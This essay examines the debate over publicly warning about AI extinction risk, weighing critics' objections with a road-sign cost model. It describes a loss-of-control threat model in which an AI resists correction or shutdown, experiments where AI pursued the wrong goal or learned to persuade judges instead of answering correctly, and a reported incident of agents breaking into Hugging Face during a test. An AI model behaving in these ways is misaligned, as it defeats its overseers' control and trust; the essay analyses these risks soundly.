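# Whether and how to warn the public about uncertain AI risks

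## The dispute over warning the public about AI

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence think more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and some think these systems could kill everyone. They cannot prove this, but they have warned the public. Hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and warnings have since appeared in interviews, books, resignation posts and paid videos. Defenders of these warnings say people need to hear about such a large danger while they can still do something about it. Opponents call the warnings fear-mongering. Until September 2026, the argument was mostly among specialists. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post that month by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, brought the argument to lawmakers, investors and millions of other people.

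A warning is a public statement that a harm may occur, made so that people can prepare for it or prevent it. Fear-mongering means spreading more fear than the evidence supports, often for gain. The term is an accusation, and hardly anyone applies it to themselves. Alarmism means inventing a threat or overstating how likely, near or severe it is, which a person can do in good faith and without gain.

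Some people who accuse AI critics of fear-mongering don't accuse all of them. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an essay from the Abundance Institute, grants that many critics of AI make levelheaded arguments. It objects to "threat inflation" and to fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change what people believe or do. On this view, not all warnings about AI are fear-mongering, and the dispute is over which ones are.

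### The harms in question

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction. In one, people cause it, by accident or on purpose, with weapons that AI helped them make. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Chatbots could also give non-experts expert knowledge about pathogens, while the price of custom-made DNA keeps falling.

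In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the report, which surveys the science and has advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still holds novices back.

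The other path is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This could happen without anyone intending harm. The argument, as Swoboda and colleagues lay it out, starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. The next premise is that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged, are useful for almost any final goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system able to improve its own design might also do so repeatedly until it became a superintelligence, far surpassing human intelligence. When people noticed that the system was not doing what they had meant and tried to correct it or switch it off,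 it would resist, because a system that no longer runs cannot reach its goal. They would fail to stop it if it was by then much better than they were at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses.

Extinction is the worst outcome on both paths, but either could also lead to disasters that fall short of it. Writers who warn about AI and writers who object to the warnings both blur this difference. Swoboda and colleagues found that they use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Strictly, extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans, but some surveys include permanent loss of human control in the same question.

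### Why the danger is uncertain

No AI system has come close to wiping out humanity, so the risk can't be estimated from how often it has happened. The proposed mechanism is a chain of reasoning about machines that nobody has built. Small experiments support some steps in that reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that an answer was right, but no better at giving right answers. Both results are evidence for the first step, the gap between what people want and what training produces, but they provide very little evidence about whether a superintelligence is coming or what it would do.

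Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, called the episode a glimpse of what people fear but described the fears themselves as still speculation. The break-in is evidence that containment can fail, but it does not show whether people could stop a system that intended to avoid human control.

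The evidence therefore differs greatly between harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists many recorded incidents and strong evidence for AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks. For catastrophic and existential risk, it lists "limited real-world exposure", with evidence mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement. According to a summary of the Bengio report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts call loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to matter.

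Experts' estimates of the danger are subjective probabilities, which express a person's degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. People in the industry call this number their "p(doom)". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, gives 10 to 20 percent, but he has also said that anyone who offers such a number is reporting a gut feeling. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports his estimate alongside those of Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who says 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Estimates would not differ this much if competent experts shared a method of measuring the risk.

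Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that researchers can still examine mechanisms, test components and collect expert judgements without a historical frequency. But he asks forecasters to specify which event they mean, since evidence that AI could contribute to a major cyberattack does not establish the odds of extinction. Adding a date makes a further claim. Saying that humanity may end by 2030 means saying that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that somebody will deploy them, that the safeguards will fail and that the result will kill everyone.

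### Who warns, and whom

The people who warn about AI have very different ties to the technology. Hinton and Bengio are scientists whose research helped create it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk run companies that sell it. Meta sells it too, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems. Some employees speak out while still in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Others speak out when they leave. Fortune (2026) describes a series of such departures, starting with Hinton's from Google in 2023, followed by Ilya Sutskever's and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024, and most recently Coxon's.

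The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit American campaign group, holds that a superintelligence built with present methods would go "catastrophically wrong", as its researcher Aaron Scher says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). ControlAI, another campaign group, pays popular video makers to spread the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as a change of strategy, after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments rather than the general public.

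The change of audience matters because people interpret the same words differently. Axios observes that inside an AI lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. A member of the public who hears it thinks of an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

### Four objections under one word

People who call warnings about AI "fear-mongering" may mean that the danger is not real. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed on everybody else, and wants critics to contest that framing before they argue about how likely extinction is. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) reports that President Trump has called the AI apocalypse a "hoax". To answer this objection, people who warn the public have to defend each step in their account of how AI could cause extinction.

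More moderate critics accept that there is a danger but dispute how it is described. Davila Montenegro sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks from AI, but no defensible basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. Big Technology similarly argues that percentages present guesswork as mathematics. Showing that a catastrophe is possible does not answer these critics, who already concede that and want evidence about its likelihood and timing.

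Another complaint is that people who warn about AI profit from doing so. The full title of Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* says that the industry does this to enrich itself. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking valuations in the trillions need to be selling something immensely powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Big Technology disagrees that the companies benefit, since talk of extinction invites pauses and hearings just when they want to sell shares to the public, but thinks that whistleblowers can build good careers on it. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) says that the technology press benefits too.

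Much of the evidence about AI risk is expert judgement, so listeners have to decide how far to trust the experts, and a financial interest is relevant to that decision. The objection therefore has some force, but a motive does not make a claim false, and Serazio himself says that the risk can be as real as the reward.

Finally, a warning may do harm even if it is true. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever executives really believe, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid the harms that AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this "distraction argument" from several critics. Its premises are that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns the attention of companies and legislators from present damage to the future. None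 of these premises concerns the probability of extinction, so even proof that the danger was real would not affect the argument. It depends instead on evidence that talk of extinction causes these effects. Swoboda and colleagues found no such evidence for the effect on investment, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the money.

Critics mix these complaints freely, so an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all. Coxon, for example, gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, shortly before an expected public offering, which Forlini (2026) notes to his credit in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. That is a strong reply to the charge that he was talking up his own stock, but it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would turn on people or whether "by the end of the decade" is a defensible date. The journalist Taylor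 Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof and predicted "terrible policy" as the result. Giving up his shares doesn't answer her complaint either, since it doesn't depend on whether he owned any.

### Three decisions

Someone who believes in an uncertain danger has to decide whether to tell people, how to word the warning, and what response to ask for. Arguments about AI warnings often treat these as one decision, though a person can get one right and another wrong. Forlini thinks Coxon was right to speak, because the public needs to hear from credible insiders and his example may encourage others. But she criticizes his wording as vague, since he cited no documents or specific instance of negligence. She also faults him for directing his appeal to fellow researchers in the laboratories and asking nothing of the public he had alarmed.

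People asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic AI risks, arguing that the subject would take all the attention from established harms to human rights. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he replies that he would see the point of the request if they had a strong argument that such a catastrophe was impossible. He says they had none, and that democracies discuss many problems at once.

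Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Davila Montenegro worries mainly about what happens when others repeat the sentence as a predicted date. Someone can object to wording such as the date, or Hubinger's 10 percent, and still want both men to say publicly what they fear.

Politicians who took Coxon's warning seriously made quite different demands. Representative Lori Trahan pointed to a bill for oversight of advanced models, Senator Bernie Sanders promised one to pause AI development, and David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's public offering to wait for an investigation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Choosing among such measures is hard because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench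 rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Someone who warns the public does not have to solve that problem first. Coxon did not try to, and when a friend asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, she had no answer from Coxon to pass on.

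## The road-closure sign: when an uncertain danger justifies a warning

One defence of public warnings about AI compares them to a road sign. Someone with good reason to think a road is closed ahead puts up a sign at the last turning before the closure. The road may turn out to be open, perhaps because the crew finished early, but drivers do not accuse that person of spreading fear. They would complain far more if they reached a barrier without warning. By this reasoning, a warning about AI is not fear-mongering just because the danger is unproven.

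Many American road signs warn of dangers that are usually absent, such as the yellow "Bridge Ices Before Road" sign. Haan, in *Bridges Freeze Before the Roads Around Them*, cites the National Weather Service's explanation that a bridge can freeze when the road leading to it is only wet, because cold air surrounds the bridge from above and below while the earth under the road holds heat. On most days a driver who slows down at the sign finds no ice. Few drivers mind, because slowing down takes a few seconds and skidding off a bridge can be fatal.

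How likely a danger has to be before a warning is worth heeding depends on those two losses, and we can calculate it exactly with simple arithmetic.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a detour costs a driver C minutes, and that driving on to a closed road costs L minutes, counting the wasted trip to the barrier and the longer way round afterwards. The chance that the road is closed is p. A driver who takes the detour loses C minutes whether or not the road is closed. A driver who ignores the sign loses L minutes if it is closed and nothing if it is open, which averages out at pL. Heeding the sign therefore gains, on average,

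pL − C

minutes. The gain is zero when p equals C/L. This is the break-even probability, above which heeding a warning costs less on average than ignoring it.

If a detour adds 10 minutes and meeting a closed road wastes 60, the detour breaks even when the chance of closure is 1/6, or about 17 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the detour saves 18 minutes on average and adds 10, for a net saving of 8. At a 10 percent chance, it saves 6 and adds 10, for a net loss of 4.

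A driver can therefore be right to ignore a sincere warning of a real danger, or to heed one that will probably prove unnecessary. At p = 0.3, the road is open on seven trips out of ten, and the detour wastes ten minutes on each of them. Over all ten trips, though, taking the detour adds 100 minutes and ignoring the sign adds 180.

### Two drivers and two signs

The same sign can be good advice for one driver and bad advice for another. Suppose two drivers each face a 10 percent chance of a closure that would delay them 60 minutes, but one's detour adds 4 minutes and the other's adds 10. Taking the detour avoids an average delay of 6 minutes, so the first driver gains 2 minutes on average and the second loses 4. If they believe the sign, what happens to them depends on its wording.

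| Sign | Driver with a 4-minute detour | Driver with a 10-minute detour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | drives on: 0 | drives on: 0 | 0 |
| "Closed" | takes the detour: +2 | takes the detour: −4 | −2 |
| "10% chance of closure" | takes the detour: +2 | drives on: 0 | +2 |

The two drivers are better off with the accurate sign than with no sign, but worse off with the sign that overstates the danger. Drivers who find the road open nine times out of ten may also stop believing the "closed" sign, a harm not included in the table.

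Exaggerating the danger does immediate harm when the true probability is below the break-even point of some of the people who read the sign. The two drivers here break even at about 7 and 17 percent, so a "closed" sign misleads one of them when the chance is between those figures, and both when it is lower. At p = 0.3, both drivers should take the detour, and either wording leads them to take it, for a combined gain of 22 minutes.

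Real road signs leave out percentages for a practical reason. SlashGear's *There's A Good Reason Why You May Not See Funny Messages* describes federal guidance that electronic highway signs should give only the necessary information, briefly and plainly, because a driver who is puzzling over a message is not watching the road. Someone reading a statement about AI has more time, so this reason does not justify leaving the probability out of an AI warning.

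Giving a probability is not enough if listeners miss it or cannot tell how seriously to take it. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) compares two attempts. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction at more than 10 percent, as if sharing a fun fact about his colleagues. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, wrote that there was "maybe" a 20 percent chance that within a year AI would prevent his readers from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Wennerberg thinks that Shlegeris and the forecast he was discussing buried the threat under dry qualifiers, and says that the protest group Stop AI, whose posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", at least makes its point clearly.

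The posters are clear, but like a "road closed" sign, they present the danger as certain. The word "could" in Jacob Coxon's resignation post is too vague to help anyone decide whether to take another road, because it is accurate whether the probability is one in three or one in a million.

### Where AI differs from a closed road

Drivers can check whether a road is closed. In Seattle, flashing signs direct drivers to a high bridge when the low one beside it is shut. West Seattle Blog's *You asked, so we asked* (2026) reports that the signs are often wrong, because the equipment is old and thieves keep stealing the wire, and that complaints go back to at least 2024. One reader had started checking the traffic cameras instead. False alarms about bridges also don't last long. More than a thousand people shared an AI-made picture of a bridge collapsing in Wyoming, Michigan, but the bridge was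 still standing and the police easily debunked the picture, according to FOX 17's *Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns*.

Nobody can inspect a superintelligence before deciding whether to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't count on a smaller accident to settle the matter first. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, answers "Maybe" and adds that people must prepare now if they want to make use of one. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their rocket well enough to find out exactly what went wrong, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted.

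Drivers also trust a road sign because they trust the body that puts it up. Jalopnik's *What Are Drivers Supposed To Do When Encountering A 'Narrows' Road Sign?* describes the federal manual that governs warning signs in the United States. A "Road Narrows" sign belongs only where the road narrows so sharply that oncoming vehicles cannot pass each other at the posted speed. The manual suggests placing it roughly 155 to 325 feet ahead where the limit is 25 miles an hour, and up to 990 feet ahead where it is 55. Anyone who sees the sign can assume that an official applied this rule. People who warn about AI have no such manual, and some of the best known make the product. TechRadar's *Experts warn that AI is an extinction-level threat*, a response to the 2023 statement on extinction, compares the warning to a car manufacturer yelling at a customer leaving the lot that the car may kill them and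 everyone they know. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman for the "Cursed Microwave" who mentions a 2 to 25 percent chance that his ovens will destroy the human race.

These comparisons fit warnings from AI companies better than the road sign does. A road crew did not cause the landslide and cannot undo it, but a manufacturer could stop selling the car, and it is reasonable to ask why it doesn't. The customer can still use the information, though. The comparison also does not fit Coxon or academic scientists, who have no such product to withdraw. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to set aside the executives' motives and judge the technical case.

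Finally, unlike road-closure signs, warnings of technological doom are common. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that people expected to destroy civilisation, and remarks that the demand for such apocalypses seems much greater than the supply. The rarer signs are, the more a driver can learn from one. Suppose one road in a hundred is closed and crews put signs at 90 percent of closed roads. If they also put signs at 1 percent of open roads by mistake, a driver who sees a sign should put the chance of closure at about 48 percent. If they put signs at half of all open roads, that chance drops below 2 percent, even though they still mark 90 percent of closed roads.

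The record of failed predictions is a good reason not to be alarmed merely because someone has predicted the end of the world. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a warning after reading the argument for it, and Palladium accepts that people should evaluate each prediction's reasoning separately. The record is also weaker evidence about extinction than about lesser disasters, because if an earlier warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. People would have survived to record mass starvation or the collapse of a society, so the failure of those predictions is fairer evidence against the people who made them.

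### A collapsed bridge and an expensive detour

A closed road wastes an hour, but if the bridge ahead has collapsed and the driver cannot see the gap in the dark, the loss L is the rest of the driver's life. Someone with forty years left would lose about 21 million minutes, so the break-even probability for a ten-minute detour falls to about one in two million. At a probability of p = 0.1, on this crude measure, any detour shorter than four years would be worth taking. The exact wording of the sign hardly matters, because every driver ought to take the detour whether it reads "bridge out" or "10% chance that the bridge is out".

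The case for heeding warnings of extinction depends on L being at least this large. Critics can accept that and still reject the conclusion, because some of the proposed detours are enormous too. The economist Tyler Cowen expects immense benefits from making intelligence more freely available, and in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) he adds that AI can help people deal with other existential risks. A halt would delay or forgo these benefits, and it would need enforcement. The episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarises his view that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

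Nobody has measured how bad a halt would be compared with extinction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it would be a twentieth as bad. A halt is then justified only if the probability of extinction is above 5 percent. According to Smith, Sam Altman of OpenAI once put that probability at about 2 percent, which would not justify a halt, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly said 25 percent, which would. If a halt were only a hundredth as bad as extinction, both estimates would justify one. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about a halt, or the reverse.

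The formula also assumes that the detour avoids the danger altogether. A halt might not. One reason a person might build a technology they thought had a 25 percent chance of wiping out their species, as Smith points out, is the belief that somebody else will build it if they don't. Cowen likewise thinks no international cooperation is on offer, and that waiting would leave the problem to China. If q is the chance of catastrophe that remains after a halt, heeding the warning gains

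(p − q)L − C.

A halt that cut the chance from 10 percent to 8 would be worth at most a fiftieth of L. Even a halt that required no sacrifice would gain nothing if q were as high as p, which could happen because other countries carried on or the world lost AI's help against other dangers. Some of the dispute over how to respond to AI warnings is about q, although the people involved usually give figures only for p.

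The AI case also differs from the example of the two drivers, where the accurate sign did better because each driver could choose a route. Hardly anyone has a private route around a catastrophe caused by AI. Smith recalls that Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 about his guns, gold, gas masks and a big patch of land in Big Sur that he could fly to, and observes that most people have nothing of the kind. Everyone else has to take the detour together or not at all, so people with different break-even points must decide through politics whether to take it. They still need an accurate p, because voters who believe a "closed" sign will support measures they would otherwise reject.

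A halt is also just one possible response, and the one with the greatest downsides. Each measure has its own break-even probability, and those with small downsides are justified even at low values of p, provided they do some good. Cowen supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has helped to fund it. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, but he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a news report in Chinese. According to the same report, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent, also wants better safety research, along with an international agreement to slow AI down. They differ greatly about the danger, but in practice they disagree mainly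 about whether to slow AI down.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

An obvious objection to the collapsed bridge example is that if L is large enough, pL exceeds C for almost any p, so anyone who can describe a sufficiently terrible outcome can demand almost any precaution. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger threatens some unimaginably large harm unless you give him your wallet, and by the formula, you should hand it over, because you can't be completely certain that he is lying. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with applying the formula to tiny probabilities.

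Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, makes a similar point in conversation with Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He cannot rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, but he compares this to the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow and do the same. People don't run around worrying about that, he says, because the probability appears to be fairly low.

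The usual reply is that the risk estimates people give for AI are not tiny. Altman's 2 percent is far above the range where Pascal's mugging arises. In a survey that Smith cites, about a third of the 800 researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 percent or more. An airline would ground an aircraft if the risk of a crash were even a small fraction of these estimates.

That answers the objection only for listeners who accept the figures. Kaplan does not, and the gap between 10 percent and one in a million is far too wide for adjustments to C or L to close. Some of the figures also cover more than extinction. Amodei's is the probability that AI dooms humanity or that things go "really, really badly", and Shlegeris's includes wars and released bioweapons that most people might survive. Multiplying all of such a probability by the harm of extinction overstates the benefit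 of a precaution.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismisses the numbers as guesswork. It also passes on a complaint from Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect extinction to come from. This is a serious criticism of any particular figure. But a listener who discards the figures still has to decide whether to take a precaution, and that decision treats p as either above or below the break-even point.

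### The right to know

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about these risks, argues that the public should be warned about them. She recalls an Uber ride in early 2020 when she and a friend were discussing reports of a new virus and how they were preparing for it. The friend wanted to speak more discreetly to avoid scaring the driver. But the friend believed in the danger as firmly as Grace did, and it threatened the driver as much as it threatened them. Grace could not see why he alone should go without the information.

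Grace is addressing people who do not dispute that a danger is real but would rather the public did not worry. Someone who keeps quiet for that reason decides for other people that they cannot cope with hearing about it. She admits that frightened people may do foolish things, such as buying too much toilet paper, starting a run on a sound bank, or marching for badly designed policies. But she thinks these harms are small compared with leaving people unable to act against a threat because nobody told them about it.

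Grace has heard the same concern about AI. When Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction, some people seem to object most to the press not explaining how he arrived at it. She agrees it would be better if people did not worry as though the risk were 20 percent when fuller information would lower their estimate to 7 percent. But she compares the complaint to telling someone who has yelled "fire!" that they should have announced a non-expert's subjective guess based on smoke and flames.

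The comparison works for fire because leaving a building takes a minute or two and staying may be fatal. Almost any probability of fire justifies leaving, so disclaimers would only waste time. The comparison also works for AI if the listener is considering a small step, such as reading more about the subject or asking a politician for an inquiry. When the proposed response is a halt to AI development, the difference between a 7 and a 20 percent risk may determine whether the halt is justified, so listeners have good reason to want the disclaimers.

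The main reply to the right-to-know argument is that the public cannot check what it hears about AI the way anyone can check for a fire by smelling smoke. A comment on *Beyond fire alarms*, an essay about why people are slow to act on risks, observes that nearly everyone has seen a fire, built a small one or been burned. No one has comparable experience of losing control of a superintelligence. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls this an exceptionally difficult time for the average person to follow AI, with some smart people taking the threat seriously and others insisting that it is hysterical nonsense.

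PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, advises supporters in its *Communication Strategy* to defer to experts and show people polls of them, because a scenario as extreme as extinction otherwise sounds crazy. Most people defer to doctors and engineers, but deference gives a clear answer only where experts broadly agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That need not contradict the polls, since a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance without thinking it imminent or scientifically established. A reader who misses this difference will think the experts both endorse and reject the same warning.

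Patients expect to hear their diagnoses even though they cannot verify most of them, so the difficulty of checking a warning does not defeat Grace's argument. It does mean that someone who raises an alarm owes the public more information with it. Davila Montenegro says that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and explain which observations would change it. He also warns that multiplying guessed probabilities for each step can mislead when the steps depend on one another. Listeners who know the assumptions can at least get a second opinion on them, which they could not do if they were told only "10 percent".

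In earlier work, Grace (2021) suggests that withholding a warning can do harm that is easy to overlook. She argues that shame about showing fear may make the public slower to act on a risk than it should be, though she does not think it paralyses people altogether. If she is right, a driver who privately suspects that the road is closed may still carry on past the turning when other cars do.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

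Uncertainty can also be an argument for going ahead. Cowen made the best-known case for this in the spring of 2023. He argues that the first people to use the printing press could not foresee how it would transform the world, and neither could the first people to burn fossil fuels. He does not think people should rebut predictions of AI catastrophe point by point. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely," he writes. In his view, destruction is easier to describe than the many ways things might hold together, so when you argue about it at length, you become more pessimistic and end up "talking yourself into an illusion of predictability". He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

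He anticipates being asked whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its ability to land. He answers that nobody can choose to stay on the ground. Most living Americans grew up in a long calm, with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change. He argues that this calm is ending anyway, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". Since he expects upheaval regardless, he would rather gain something from it, and he concludes, "We should take the plunge."

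Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Ignorance about an outcome is not evidence that the outcome will be good. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring.

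In Kaplan's example, aliens might land tomorrow but have given no sign of it, so it makes sense to ignore them. In Alexander's, the aliens are already visible through a telescope. Which example AI resembles depends on whether the progress of recent years counts as a sighting, and pointing to uncertainty can't settle that.

Alexander then considers three stronger arguments that Cowen might have meant. One is that very few things have ever threatened to kill all humans, so the estimated risk from AI should stay very low without strong evidence. He objects that the result depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one roughly a dozen times, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which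 suggests a rate near 100 percent. Neither rate deserves much trust without a reason to think it rests on the right comparison.

Another possible argument is that there are so many possible futures that each must be improbable. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and if killing everyone is one scenario in a hundred, it has a 1 percent chance. Alexander points out that a clever enough person could lower the estimate to half a percent by inventing another hundred scenarios. The method assumes that the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, which they may not be. Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely has the same weakness, because "everyone dies" is a broad outcome that many specific scenarios would produce, and their probabilities add up.

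The last candidate rule assigns a probability of zero to anything without proof. In Alexander's counterexample, doctors in early 2020 found no studies on whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public that there was no evidence it could, but it did. ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from a technology think tank in Washington, comes close to this reasoning when it contrasts the real horrors of viruses and atomic bombs with AI risks that it calls "vague and speculative". It is right that alarmists bear the burden of giving evidence. But if they don't give enough, the probability is still unknown, and we would have to estimate it from other considerations, such as what has happened in similar cases.

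Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is not much better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50 percent chance. Applied to AI, the rule would give a 50 percent chance each to the claims that it will kill everyone, that it will make everyone immortal, and that it will fizzle out. At most one of those can happen, so the numbers cannot all be right. The rule depends on how one divides up the possibilities, just like the counting of scenarios that he criticises. But his case does not rest on this rule. At the time he put the chance of extinction at 33 percent, after what he describes as a lot of thought, and he objected that Cowen had offered no number and no specific argument for a low one.

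It is not clear that Cowen commits the fallacy as Alexander states it. He expects many bad disruptions and thinks the good will considerably outweigh them, which is different from saying that everything will be fine. His claim that there is no stasis to preserve is about q, the danger that remains if people refuse to go ahead, and radical uncertainty about AI does not undermine it. His argument is weaker when he moves from "No one can foresee those futures!" to calling the catastrophic ones distant, because calling them distant is a forecast. His printing press example does not help him much here either. Nobody could have foreseen how nuclear power would change the world over a century, but engineers could still work out that a particular reactor design might melt down.

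The two men were still making versions of these arguments in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, part of an exchange with Pinker, Alexander grants that AI progress will level off eventually, but says there is no compelling argument that it will do so just short of human ability. Not knowing where progress will stop is no reason to think it will stop somewhere safe. Cowen's question for people who predict disaster was "why don't you short the market?", which Shapira discussed in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Shorting a share means betting that its price will fall, so the question implies that people who really expected a catastrophe would be placing such bets. It does not work well as a test of belief in extinction, because nobody would be left to pay out or collect. It has more force against a forecast like Shlegeris's, in which wars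 or released bioweapons could disrupt ordinary life within a year, since share prices would probably fall while there were still investors to profit.

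## The charge that warnings spread fear of something imaginary

The road-sign argument assumes that whoever puts up the sign has good reason to think the road is closed. Many critics say AI warnings have no such basis. They think the danger exists only in films, novels and thought experiments, so a warning about it frightens people for nothing.

Andrew Ng, who helped launch Google Brain, called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. According to Asianet Newsable, he accepts that AI brings real risks, such as cyberattacks, but wants the industry to treat them as engineering problems and improve its tests and safeguards. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, an earlier letter in The Batch, Ng described seeking out people who feared extinction and asking how they thought it would happen. Their answers included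 a malicious person using AI to make a biological weapon, and an AI system inadvertently wiping people out, as people have done to other species. Ng found these answers "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to saying that extinction could happen. Like Jerry Kaplan, he compared extinction by AI to an attack by aliens, which he could not rule out either.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also cites engineering when he rejects a broad slowdown. He says "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one", and that companies can move fast and pause when a system isn't safe. He is objecting to laws and slowdowns more than to warnings, since a company that is ready to pause must think its system might be unsafe.

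Ball thinks the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, along with a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. When Geoffrey Hinton told *Newsnight* that a risk above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims came from. But a fear can begin in fiction and still be justified, as H. G. Wells showed when he wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, decades before they existed.

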